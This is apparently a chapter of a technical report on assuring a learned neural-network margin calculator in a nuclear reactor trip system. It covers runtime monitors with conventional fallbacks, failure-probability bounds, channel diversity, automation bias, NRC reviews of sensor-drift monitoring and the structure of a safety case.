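If the network helps to control the plant, the monitor has to act before the reactor reaches a limit. Suppose the reactor trips at a margin ratio of 1.3, the fastest permitted rod movement can lower the ratio by 0.02 per second, and the fallback controller needs three seconds to stop the fall. The monitor then has to switch to the fallback while the ratio is still above 1.36. It also needs its own conservative calculation of the ratio, because the network's estimate may be wrong.

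The designer also has to decide when the network gets control back. In the telecommunications paper *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025), the monitor returns control to the AI system once that system recovers. In a protection channel, this automatic return could hide an intermittent fault, and inputs near the edge of the verified region could make control switch back and forth. Requiring a technician to reset the switch avoids both problems.

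### The failure bound with a fallback

Suppose again that 0.5% of demands fall outside the verified region. The monitor misses 1% of these, perhaps because a faulty reading makes the inputs appear to be inside, and a cautious assessor assumes that the network then fails. The other 99% go to the conventional formula, which fails on 1% of the demands it receives. These demands contribute

0.005 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

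to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Without the monitor and fallback, they would contribute 0.005, which is fifty times as much.

The multiplication is correct only if each rate applies to the demands that actually reach that step. An assessor usually has rates from other conditions and so has to assume all of the following:

- The monitor misses no more demands in real accidents than it did in testing.
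- The formula fails no more often on the demands it receives from the monitor than on the ones used to measure its 1%.
- No shared fault, such as a calibration error in all the pressure transmitters, defeats the monitor and the formula together.
- The switch itself works.
- Each 1% is the chance that the function fails in all four channels together, because the channels run the same software.

The assumption about the formula is probably the weakest. Conditions outside the network's verified region may also not have been covered by the experiments the formula is based on. If the formula fails on 20% of these demands instead of 1%, the result rises to 0.005 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2), or just over 0.001, which uses up the network's whole target. The developer should therefore test the formula on demands from outside the region rather than on a general sample.

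The calculation also assumes that the proof holds inside the region. In the earlier example, the reference model was more than 0.05 too high in another 0.2% of demands, all of them inside the region. The monitor wouldn't reject those, so the bound becomes 0.0021 even with the fallback. If the formula could trip the reactor at any time, without waiting for the monitor, it might catch these errors too. If the formula failed 1% of the time, the bound would then be (0.005 + 0.002) × 0.01, or 0.00007. This works only if the formula and the reference model don't share the same error, and engineers may well have fitted both to the same experiments.

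However, letting the formula trip the reactor at any time has a commercial cost. If the plant relies on the network to run at slightly higher power, the formula's estimate at that power may fall below its own trip limit, tripping the reactor even though the network's estimate is correct. The switched arrangement only delays the trip until the monitor first rejects an input. The plant can therefore use the network's extra accuracy only at power levels where the formula would not trip the reactor, perhaps with a slightly less cautious limit on the formula.

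A plant that wants more safety rather than more power has the simpler option of keeping its conventional trip unchanged and allowing the network only to add trips. A wrong network could then shut the reactor down unnecessarily but couldn't stop the conventional system from acting, provided the two are isolated. The plant would claim no safety credit for the network, though it might still catch some demands that the formula misses.

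### Identical networks and shared sensors

Voting can't replace a fallback if all four channels run the same network, because identical copies share any systematic software fault. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, such faults are the dominant common-cause concern in operating experience with digital I&C, and design diversity is the established defence.

Networks trained separately may still not be diverse enough. ONR's 2021 study calculates that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99.1% of the time, but it warns that all five may miss an object that was absent from their training data. Margin networks trained on the same bundle tests could likewise all be wrong about conditions those tests did not cover.

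Two networks are more likely to fail together if the same demands are hard for both. Suppose 5% of demands are hard, and each network fails on one in five of those and on none of the others. Each then has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01. If their failures were independent across all demands, both would fail on one demand in 10,000. But because they fail only on hard demands, the combined rate is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.002, even if their failures are independent within that group, which is twenty times higher.

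Using different technologies reduces this overlap. A plant could run the network in two of its four channels and a conventional formula in the other two. If both networks miss a demand, the two formulas still provide the two votes needed for a trip. But if technicians take one formula channel out for testing, the other formula can provide only one vote, so the networks' mistake can prevent the trip. During testing, the plant would have to require fewer votes from the remaining channels, for example by counting the missing channel as a vote to trip.

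Even a network and a formula can fail together if they share an input or a requirement, and better software wouldn't fix that. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, model groups of components that share an input, a functional requirement or a design. The network and the formula have different designs, but they share an input if both use the same flow transmitter, and they share a requirement if both rely on the same accident analysis.

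The usual remedy for shared sensors is to have the second channel measure a different physical quantity. It could infer a loss of flow from the speed of the coolant pumps instead of the flow transmitters, though it would then miss a blockage that leaves the pumps running normally. The software that cleans up a signal also needs diversity. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the example of an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data, which had no diverse backup.

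### A simple channel that may be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is justified. Littlewood had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, whose primary protection system contained about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The hard-wired secondary system was much simpler, so an assessor might give it a reasonable probability of having no design faults.

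Let channel A be the complex one, with a pfd of pA, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. Either channel can trip the reactor, so the system fails only if both fail. Channel B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect channel B, that it fails on every demand on which A fails. The system's pfd is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
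3. Imperfection is a permanent property of B and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

So

system pfd ≤ pA × pB

If the margin network has a pfd of 0.01 and the simple channel has a 0.01 probability of being imperfect, the bound on the system's pfd is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The same multiplication would be wrong for two channels that each have a pfd of 0.01, because both may be more likely to fail on the same demands.

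This would make testing much easier, because supporting a pfd of 0.01 for the network at 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure, compared with about 30,000 for a pfd of 0.0001. The assessor also has to work out how confident to be in the combined result. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule for this from related work, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.01 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.01, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 0.0001.

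The claim holds only if the two channels share very little equipment, the tests of channel A come from the demand profile and have a sound reference, and channel B is perfect with respect to what the plant needs, not just its own specification. A single failure in B's final tests invalidates the claim, because a channel that has failed once is certainly imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the channel entirely. They leave out hardware failures, which need a separate calculation.

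The need for perfection rules out some obvious choices for channel B. A low-pressure trip is simple enough to verify completely, but it does nothing when a pump stops and the pressure stays normal. It is therefore certainly imperfect as a backup for the margin function, so pB is 1 and the bound is no better than the network's own pfd. Channel B would have to respond to every demand that the network handles. Four comparators could do this by tripping the reactor whenever pressure, temperature, flow or power leaves a fixed range. But the ranges would have to be narrow enough to keep the ratio above 1.2 even with all four inputs at their worst values together, and ranges that narrow might cause trips during ordinary power changes.

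An assessor also has to allow for doubts that affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby represent these by a probability C that both channels share a fault and fail together, which gives a bound of about

C + pA × pB

They suggest a value of 0.00001 for C, in line with a limit that UK nuclear assessors place on claims about common-cause faults. With pA at 0.001 and pB at 0.01, their bound is about 0.00002. For the margin network, C may well be larger. If an assessor has 0.1% doubt about a shared sensor or the accident analysis, the bound is about 0.001, and further work on either channel would hardly reduce it.

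The value of pB is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 0.01 to 0.0001 credible for a simple channel with a thorough formal proof, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such a probability. Two later papers continue this work. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* is about how to support a value for pB. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

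### Functions with no simple monitor

A monitor can work as specified and still cause harm if it checks for the wrong condition. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. Its monitoring software treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data bus. When the aircraft did roll that fast, the software reset the bus, and the displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

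An input check in a protection channel could mistake a real accident for a transmitter fault. Suppose the check treats any pressure drop of more than 10 bar in a second as a fault. A large break in the cooling system could cause such a drop. The mistake is harmless if the channel responds by signalling a trip, but if it keeps using the last "good" reading of 155 bar, it hides the accident.

Suppressing a monitor to avoid false alarms is also risky. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them appeared to be working but couldn't send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks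 would have revealed the problem earlier, probably without many false alarms. They recommend taking the monitored properties from the system's safety case instead of the component's software requirements, which may be wrong.

That advice is hard to follow for the thermal margin because no sensor measures the true ratio, so every monitor relies on a formula or on indirect signs such as low flow. It is harder still for a camera model that looks for fire, because no short program can decide whether an image contains smoke. The plant could install ordinary smoke detectors beside the camera. The detectors would provide a verifiable trip or alarm, and the camera would give earlier warning. CNSC, ONR and NRC accept that in some uses conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure. A designer who can't find a workable monitor should use the model for a less important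 function.

Guidance from other industries differs on how far a monitor can lower the requirements for the component it supervises. Littlewood and Rushby report that aviation guidelines allow a system to reach the highest assurance level if its monitor meets that level, even when the operational channel meets only a lower one. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) is more cautious. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) recommends running learned components inside a "safety cage" architecture but excludes category A software, the most critical ECSS class. The aviation rule was written with conventional software in mind, so it only weakly supports using a trained model in a reactor trip system.

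### Unnecessary trips

Each additional channel that can trip the reactor can also trip it unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the second channel's contribution by multiplying the probability that it has a fault that causes unnecessary trips by the rate at which such a fault would cause them. Suppose the network causes 0.08 unnecessary trips a year. If the second channel has a 2% chance of a fault that would cause one a year, it adds 0.02 a year. The total is then 0.1 a year, which reaches the invented limit of one in ten years without including hardware failures.

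Designers can reduce the rate of spurious trips by voting within each type of channel. Four copies of the second channel with two-out-of-four voting would prevent one faulty transmitter from tripping the reactor, but a software fault common to all four could still trip it. Designers could also set the second channel's limits further from normal operation, but it would then react later and might miss the mildest demands.

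A fallback makes a detector's false rejections less disruptive. If a rejection transfers the decision to a conventional formula, the reactor trips only when the formula gives too low a margin. The plant could then tolerate a false rejection every week instead of one in ten years, as long as it operates where the formula gives enough margin to avoid a trip.

### People as the check

When the network is used in an advisory role, operators can check its estimates before acting on them, but they tend to check less often as the system proves reliable. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews the evidence on this "automation bias". It focuses on people who review safety documents, and its evidence comes mostly from medicine and aviation because nuclear evidence is scarce.

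In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI assistance raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased assistance lowered it to 11.3 points below the clinicians' unaided level. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points below that level, and the difference between the two biased conditions was not statistically significant. This suggests that an explanation beside the margin estimate cannot be relied on to make operators notice a mistake.

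Experts were less vulnerable than novices to relying too much on automation, but they were not immune. Adding people doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. In cockpit simulations, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert did so anyway.

An assessor can't treat a human check as an independent channel with a fixed failure rate, because operators may check less often as they come to trust the component. Suppose operators catch 90% of wrong margin estimates when they do a full comparison with a conventional calculation. If after a year of good results they do that comparison only one time in ten, they catch 9% overall.

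Some measures can slow this decline. Stein reports that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that it works better when operators face deliberate failures than when they are only told failures are possible. He also reports that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, both in overlooking problems the automation didn't flag and in following its bad advice. He recommends structured independent verification and periodic exercises without the AI. In the control room, operators could record the conventional result before the screen shows the network's. Software could compare the two every time and raise an alarm if they disagree, so operators would have to decide what to do about a discrepancy but wouldn't have to find it.

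## How regulators and laboratories have reviewed learned monitoring of instruments

A learned model can do less harm if people have weeks to find its mistakes, as they do when it checks sensor calibration. The NRC accepted this use in principle in 2000 without reviewing the algorithms. In 2025 it took part in a mock review of a fault-diagnosis tool. The reviewers asked much more detailed questions about a model that was easier to understand.

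### Estimating what a sensor should read

US plants have traditionally checked every safety-related transmitter at each refuelling outage. A technician applies a series of known inputs to the transmitter, compares its output with each, and adjusts it if necessary. The NRC's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, whose first volume appeared in 2006, cites studies in which fewer than 5% of the 50 to 150 channels calibrated needed maintenance. At $900 to $2,000 per calibration, a plant with 100 channels would spend at least $90,000 to find fewer than five that needed maintenance. The technicians also receive a radiation dose and occasionally miscalibrate an instrument that was working.

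On-line monitoring checks for drift by comparing each reading from the running plant with its estimated value. The difference is called the residual. Engineers can make this comparison once a quarter on a separate computer.

The simplest estimate is an average of redundant sensors. Suppose four pressure transmitters read 154.9, 155.0, 155.1 and 157.0 bar, and the fourth has drifted. Its reading raises the average to 155.5 bar, so it appears to be only 1.5 bar too high. An algorithm from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US utilities, reduces this effect by giving less weight to readings that differ from the others. If the fourth reading gets no weight, the estimate is 155.0 bar and the fourth transmitter's residual is 2.0 bar.

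Averages can't reveal a drift that affects all the sensors equally. In 1987, oil leaked slowly from the sealed sensing modules of a group of pressure transmitters at Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut, and the transmitters all drifted in the same direction. A model that also uses other measurements, such as temperature and flow, might detect such a drift.

The Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), developed at Argonne National Laboratory, is a model of this kind. It stores a set of past plant states, each a list of sensor readings taken when the sensors were working. For new readings, it calculates

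w = G⁻¹k

where k lists how similar the new readings are to each stored state, and G contains the similarities between the stored states themselves. The estimate is the sum of the stored states, each multiplied by its weight in w.

Suppose two stored states each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other. If the new readings have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to these states, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the stored pressures are 155 and 153 bar, the estimate is 0.8 × 155 + 0.2 × 153, or 154.6 bar. A transmitter that reads 156.1 bar then has a residual of 1.5 bar.

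The arithmetic is easy to follow, but a reviewer can't tell from it how accurate the estimates will be. Their accuracy depends on the stored states and the similarity measure, and the developers kept that measure and the method for selecting states proprietary.

### The NRC's safety evaluation

In 1998, EPRI asked the NRC to let plants calibrate transmitters less often if they used on-line monitoring. Plants would calibrate at least one transmitter in each redundant group at every outage, along with any that the monitoring had flagged. With four transmitters in a group and a two-year fuel cycle, a transmitter that was never flagged could go eight years between calibrations.

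The NRC replied in July 2000 with a safety evaluation, which EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) reprints in full. The staff found four weaknesses compared with ordinary calibration:

- Monitoring checks a sensor only at the plant's present operating point, which is usually well away from the trip setting.
- The estimate is less accurate than a technician's reference signal.
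- Its accuracy isn't traceable to national measurement standards.
- Technicians inspect the instruments less often.

EPRI replied that the two methods should be compared as a whole. A transmitter that drifts out of tolerance one month into an 18-month cycle could remain in service for the other 17 months, while quarterly monitoring could detect the drift within three months. The staff agreed that this benefit outweighed a small loss of accuracy, provided each plant bounded the estimate's uncertainty and allowed for it in its calculations.

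The staff did not review EPRI's averaging algorithm or MSET, and left the choice of algorithm to each plant. This was not because MSET was still hypothetical. Olshan (2000), in *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff's Review of EPRI Topical Report*, records that three power reactors were already using it. The NRC approved only the general concept and set 14 requirements for any plant that wanted to reduce its calibrations:

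| Subject | What the plant has to do |
|---|---|
| Effect on safety (requirements 1 and 10) | Show that the weaknesses have an insignificant effect, bound the estimate's uncertainty and keep several layers of defence against instrument failure |
| Choice of instruments (2 and 4) | Exclude those that normally read near either end of their range, and justify the allowance for checking only one point |
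| Algorithm (3) | Distinguish a drifting sensor from a changing plant, or use procedures that achieve the same result |
| Limits on the residual (5 to 9) | Calculate them consistently with the trip settings and the accident analysis |
| Isolation (11) | Keep the monitoring equipment from interfering with the safety instruments |
| Quality (12 and 13) | Apply nuclear quality assurance, verify and validate the software, and control its versions |
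| Testing (14) | Test all functions with simulated signals of known accuracy before first use and before each scheduled check |

Requirement 14 is especially useful for an opaque model. A tester can add a known drift of 2 bar to one simulated signal and see whether the program flags it, without knowing how the program works. The result covers only the drifts and plant conditions that the tester tries.

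The calibrations at each outage also provide an independent check on the model. Suppose five transmitters, each in a different group of four, have drifted and the model has missed all five. If technicians calibrate one transmitter from each group, they have about a 76% chance of finding at least one of the five. Repeated findings of this kind would show that the model was unreliable, even if nobody could explain why.

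### Extrapolating from one operating point

The pressure transmitter described earlier covers 110 to 190 bar, normally reads 155 bar and has to be accurate at the trip limit of 130 bar. A residual at 155 bar is good evidence of the error at 130 bar if the transmitter has a "zero shift", which adds the same error at every pressure. In a "reverse span shift", the error grows towards the low end of the range. If it grows linearly from zero at 190 bar, an error of 1 bar at 155 bar means an error of about 1.7 bar at 130 bar.

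EPRI had studied about 6,700 calibrations from 18 plants to see how often this matters. Drift was as likely to be upwards as downwards, redundant transmitters did not tend to drift together, and reverse span shifts were less common than forward ones. EPRI used the data to calculate an allowance for checking a single point. The NRC accepted this allowance for the types of instrument in the study. For other types, a plant must analyse their calibration history or, if it lacks the data, show that they perform at least as well as a similar instrument in the study.

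Some instruments can't be monitored this way. Auxiliary feedwater flow is zero in normal operation, so a flow transmitter that has failed at zero gives the same reading as a working one.

### Allowing for the model's error

The NRC's technical review explains how to set a limit on the residual when the model itself is uncertain. A plant's trip settings already include an allowance for sensor drift and calibration errors. The model's error uses up part of that allowance. If the sources of error are independent, the limit is

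limit = √(D² + T² + C² − M² − P²)

D is the allowed drift, T and C are the accuracies of the test equipment and the calibration, M is the largest expected error in the model's estimate, and P is the allowance for checking only one point. With quarterly checks and an 18-month fuel cycle, the plant sets D to 15/18 of its normal drift allowance, which allows for three more months of drift before the next check.

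Suppose the normal drift allowance is 1.2% of the instrument's span, so D is 1.0%. Let T and C each be 0.5% and P be 0.25%.

| Model's error, M | Limit on the residual |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.09% |
| 1.0% | 0.66% |
| 1.2% | None, because the errors use up the whole allowance |

If a residual reaches the limit, the plant must declare the channel inoperable. If it reaches only a second, lower limit, the plant must schedule a calibration at the next outage. An inaccurate model therefore leads to more calibrations, and a very inaccurate one is useless. The plant pays for the extra calibrations caused by the model's uncertainty, and the regulator doesn't have to understand the model as long as M is right.

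The formula may still allow too much error in an individual transmitter. With M at 1.0%, a transmitter with a residual of 0.66% could be off by about 1.7% if the model's error hid the rest, while the combined allowance for drift, test equipment and calibration is only 1.22%. The NRC requires high confidence that an accepted transmitter's drift is within the value used for the trip settings. Subtracting the errors directly would better support that confidence, but it would reduce the limit to about 0.2%.

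The review also describes a stricter method, in which the plant draws an uncertainty band around the residual and acts when the edge of the band reaches the limit. In the review's example of a slowly drifting instrument, the plant must act almost a year earlier with a wide band than with a narrow one.

Both methods depend on a good estimate of M. EPRI had argued that MSET's past performance and a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with random variations, would provide the evidence for this estimate. NRC contractors at the University of Tennessee considered the problem much more complicated. Their review lists assumptions that a plant would have to check, including that the training data are free of errors and cover all future operating conditions.

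The assumption of error-free data can easily be wrong. If a transmitter was already reading 1% too high when the plant collected the training data, the model treats that reading as normal and the residual stays near zero. Repeating the training with random variations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every version of the data contains it. The plant can reduce this risk by collecting the training data soon after a full calibration. The contractors studied the assumptions more closely in a second volume with the same title (Hines, Garvey and colleagues, 2008).

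A plant also has to repeat its uncertainty analysis if the algorithm changes. In 2004, a dispute over intellectual property led one supplier to replace MSET with a different algorithm in its monitoring software. The change did not affect the NRC's approval of the general concept, but error estimates for the old algorithm provide little information about the new one's errors.

### What plants have been allowed to do

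According to the NRC's review, EDF in France had its regulator's approval to monitor sensors at all 54 of its nuclear stations, using an averaging method similar to EPRI's. Several US plants were using MSET or its successor by 2005, and at Palo Verde in Arizona MSET had detected a failed temperature sensor and a failed pump seal. But a US plant needed a licence amendment before it could calibrate sensors less often, and V.C. Summer in South Carolina was still preparing to apply for one.

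The US approvals that followed much later use a simpler method. In August 2021, the NRC approved a generic report from the Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation (AMS) that plants can cite in their applications. AMS announced that Units 1 and 2 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to use it. On an undated web page, the company reports approved licence amendments for six reactor units and applications for 11 more.

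The AMS method compares each pressure, level or flow transmitter with the average of its redundant group, so it doesn't need a trained model. According to the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, drift monitoring could identify 31 of the 35 failure modes found in an analysis of three transmitter types. The others involved changes in the fluid inside the transmitter or blocked holes that slow its response. AMS proposed a separate analysis of signal noise to detect slow responses. The NRC staff worried that a whole group might drift together unnoticed, and asked AMS for historical evidence on how likely this was. The method also limits how long a group can go without having at least one transmitter calibrated.

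These approvals are weak precedents for learned monitoring because the reviewers didn't have to judge a trained model. They do show that the NRC will let plants calibrate less often based on operating data.

Suppliers still argue for learned models. Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) compares a learned pattern-recognition model with several kinds of average on four water-level transmitters in a steam generator. One transmitter drifted towards the simple average and so appeared to agree with it better, while the learned model's predictions reportedly stayed accurate. Simple averages can hide drift in this way, but the company tested only one drift in one group of transmitters. A simple average was also a poor choice for that group because one of the four transmitters had a wider range than the others. Better averages correct for constant differences between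 instruments, but Westinghouse withheld much of its comparison with them as proprietary.

### A mock application for fault diagnosis

The second review began with a tool whose developers could explain how it worked. Argonne prepared a mock safety application for the tool, Sandia National Laboratories developed the framework for evaluating it, and the NRC worked with both. Vilim and colleagues presented the exercise in September 2025.

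Argonne's PRO-AID tool diagnoses faults in a system that purifies liquid sodium at a test facility for advanced reactors. The main component is a cold trap, which cools the sodium until impurities crystallise and stay behind. If crystals block the trap, less sodium flows through it. A faulty flow sensor can also indicate reduced flow, so the tool has to determine which cause is more likely.

To set up the diagnostic tool, engineers calibrate a physics model of the system with training data and calculate the uncertainties of the sensors and the model. During operation, the tool compares the model's predictions with the measurements and treats significant differences as symptoms. A reasoning program then combines these symptoms with the prior probability of each fault to rank the possible faults.

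In this invented example of the ranking, only three explanations are possible, and the symptoms are a low flow reading and a high pressure drop across the trap. If the symptoms are independent of each other under each explanation, the tool can multiply the probabilities in each row and divide each product by the sum of the products.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of low flow reading | Chance of high pressure drop | Probability after both symptoms |
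|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked cold trap | 1% | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Faulty flow sensor | 2% | 50% | 2% | 3% |
| No fault | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Based on the low flow reading alone, the three explanations are about equally likely. The pressure drop makes a blocked trap by far the most likely. But if the engineers had set the prior probability of a blockage at 0.1% instead of 1%, the final figure would be about 65%. A reviewer can see where the prior enters the calculation and ask where it came from.

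### The two evaluation steps

Sandia divided its evaluation into two steps. In the first, reviewers decide whether the applicant's safety analysis report is ready for review. They use a four-level scale, which Vilim and colleagues took from the Trust Calibration Maturity Model published by Steinmetz and colleagues in 2025:

| Subject | Level 1: not addressed | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
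|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence, tested on a broad benchmark | Medium confidence, tested on the specific task | High confidence, tested with end users, strong uncertainty estimates |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Some consideration | Significant consideration, explained to users | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have a rough idea of how it works | Users have a useful idea | Users have an accurate idea |
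| Safety and security | Unknown | Known weaknesses, basic protection | Measured weaknesses, broad protection | Confidentiality and high confidence in integrity |
| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and suited to the task | Also adapts to the user and task |

In the second step, the reviewers use the same five subjects to assess the safety of the whole system. They ask how well the model performs, whether it might behave unexpectedly in use, whether it is correct, whether someone could tamper with it, and whether users might misread it or trust it too much. Vilim and colleagues stress the effect on the whole system because the most accurate model may not produce the safest system.

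The scale helps an applicant find gaps before submitting a report, but it can't show that a tool is safe enough. The presentation doesn't define "high confidence" numerically or set a minimum level for any use. The invented margin network might reach level 3 for performance after tests on the plant's own fuel but stay at level 1 for transparency. Whether that combination is acceptable depends on what the network is used for. In a protection channel, it would leave the probability of failure on demand unproven.

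### The questions put to the applicant

The reviewers' requests for more information fell into three groups:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Method | How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing? How well did the model perform on the test data? How did they verify the physics-based parts? |
| Behaviour | How does accuracy vary with each input? What happens when a faulty sensor is removed? |
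| Use in the plant | What performance is required before use? How can staff check that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated? How should they set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities? When does the model need recalibrating? How does the tool decide that a sensor is faulty? How does it fit into maintenance procedures? |

Most of the questions concern use in the plant. Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should consider deployment carefully during research and that reviewers should examine it closely. For example, the physics model can't be used alone to set the right detection threshold, because the threshold depends on the consequences of missed blockages and false alarms.

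The exercise did not set a required accuracy. Vilim and colleagues listed deriving it from the model's effect on system safety as future work. Without that figure, reviewers can find out how accurate the tool is but not whether it is accurate enough. The presentation included no verdict on the application, and the team expected to publish a full report in early 2026.

### How the two reviews compare

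| | Calibration monitoring | Sodium purification |
|---|---|---|
| Checked directly | The general concept and the drift data; each plant then had to verify its own software | Reviewers asked about the data, test results and physics-based parts |
| Bounded by analysis | The model's error and the error from checking one point, both deducted from the drift allowance | Sensor and model uncertainties, but without an accuracy target based on safety |
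| Left to operation | Quarterly checks, functional tests and the calibration of at least one transmitter per group at each outage | Thresholds, recalibration and the response to a diagnosis |

The earlier review is more useful for an opaque model, even though the NRC staff never examined one, because it connects the model's error to a safety limit and requires regular measurements that could expose a mistake. The 2025 exercise covers the model itself more thoroughly, but some of its questions are much easier to answer for a physics-based tool. Argonne's engineers can check an equation for sodium flow against known physics, but the developer of an opaque network has no such equation and would have to answer the question about correctness with tests or proofs of the network's behaviour.

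Dennis says that the NRC's evaluation from 2000 and its technical review still inform the requirements for modern AI. Their approach should work well for other models that monitor sensors, because technicians can remove a transmitter from service and measure its true error. It works poorly for the margin network because no measurement during an outage can reveal the true thermal margin during an accident. The developer could still deduct the network's error from the trip limit in the same way, but would have to estimate that error using test rigs and simulators.

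## Building a safety case from incomplete evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The margin network's safety case has to combine a proof over part of the input range, tests on simulated demands, a monitor and a conventional formula to support the claim that the margin calculation fails on at most one demand in a thousand.

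Compliance with standards isn't enough to make the safety case. Standards leave a gap for AI, and developers have to fill it with another kind of safety argument, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often set out a case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "inside the verified region, the estimate is at most 0.04 above the reference model". The evidence might be a verifier's output, and the argument explains why that output establishes the claim. *Some issues in the Assurability of safety-critical digital systems* (Eskins and Birla, 2024), a set of slides giving the personal views of two NRC staff, adds that a claim holds only under stated assumptions and conditions. The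 case must therefore list these too.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for deductive steps between claims, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. The main step for the margin network can meet this standard. Every demand is either inside or outside the verified region. Inside it, the estimate falls below 1.3 in time if the reference model is accurate enough. Outside it, the channel signals a trip if the monitor rejects the inputs and the formula then gives a low enough margin. Where a developer can't yet complete a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported claim labelled "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the gap.

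Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends separating three kinds of argument: how the design controls each hazard, why the evidence deserves confidence, and what the operators must do. The proof of agreement with the reference model belongs in the argument about hazards, the check by a second verifier in the argument about confidence, and the fuel check at each refuelling in the argument about operators. Hawkins finds that safety cases which mix these arguments tend to be long-winded and hide the main argument.

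### The margin network's record

The table sets out the safety case using invented test results. "Tested" means a sample supports the claim at 95% confidence. "Assumed" means the plant relies on the claim without direct evidence, and "open" means the evidence is too weak to rely on. Every assumed or open claim needs a guard, a restriction on use or a refusal.

| Claim | Evidence | Status | Owner |
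|---|---|---|---|
| The installed program computes the function that the weights define | Checked code generation and a certified compiler | Proved | |
| Inside the region, the estimate is at most 0.04 above the reference model | Two verifiers that share no code | Proved | |
| At most 0.5% of demands fall outside the region | 38 of 10,000 simulated demands did | Tested | |
| The monitor misses at most 1% of those demands | 299 simulated demands, no misses | Tested | |
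| The formula fails on at most 1% of the demands it receives | 299 such demands, no failures | Tested | |
| Simulated demands match the plant's | Comparison with a few plant events | Assumed | Restriction: no operation in modes the simulator leaves out |
| No shared fault defeats the monitor and the formula together | Design review | Assumed | Guard: a separate trip on pump speed |
| The core contains only the fuel design used in the bundle tests | Fuel records | Assumed | Restriction: a check at every refuelling |
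| The reference model is more than 0.05 too high in at most 0.09% of demands | Bundle tests, but too few | Open | Refusal, unless a guard can cover it |
| No simpler method would do the job | None yet | Open | Refusal: use the formula alone |

By the earlier calculation, demands outside the region contribute about 0.0001 to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). That leaves 0.0009 of the 0.001 target for errors in the reference model. Three of the figures behind the 0.0001 are each only 95% certain. By the rule of adding doubts, the total doubt is 15%, so an assessor can be 85% confident in the result.

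The claim about the reference model is hard to support. Showing a rate of 0.0009 at 95% confidence takes about 3,300 independent bundle tests in which the model is never more than 0.05 too high, and a supplier is unlikely to have that many for one fuel design. Using the formula as a guard would help more than further testing. If the formula can trip the reactor at any time and misses only 1% of the reference model's errors, those errors can occur in almost one demand in ten without exceeding the target. About 30 bundle tests would support that rate. But the plant would then lose most of the network's extra power, and the formula may share the reference model's errors.

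The last claim comes from the UK's safety principles, under which designers should avoid complexity in safety systems. ONR's 2021 study concludes that a safety case will very probably have to show that the AI component is necessary and explain why a simpler design couldn't do the same job.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason to doubt the case a "defeater". A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a bundle test in which the reference model is 0.08 too high. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For instance, an assessor might discover that the 299 tests of the monitor were variations on 20 transients. Twenty independent tests can support a miss rate no lower than about 14%, which would raise the out-of-region contribution from 0.0001 to about 0.0007.

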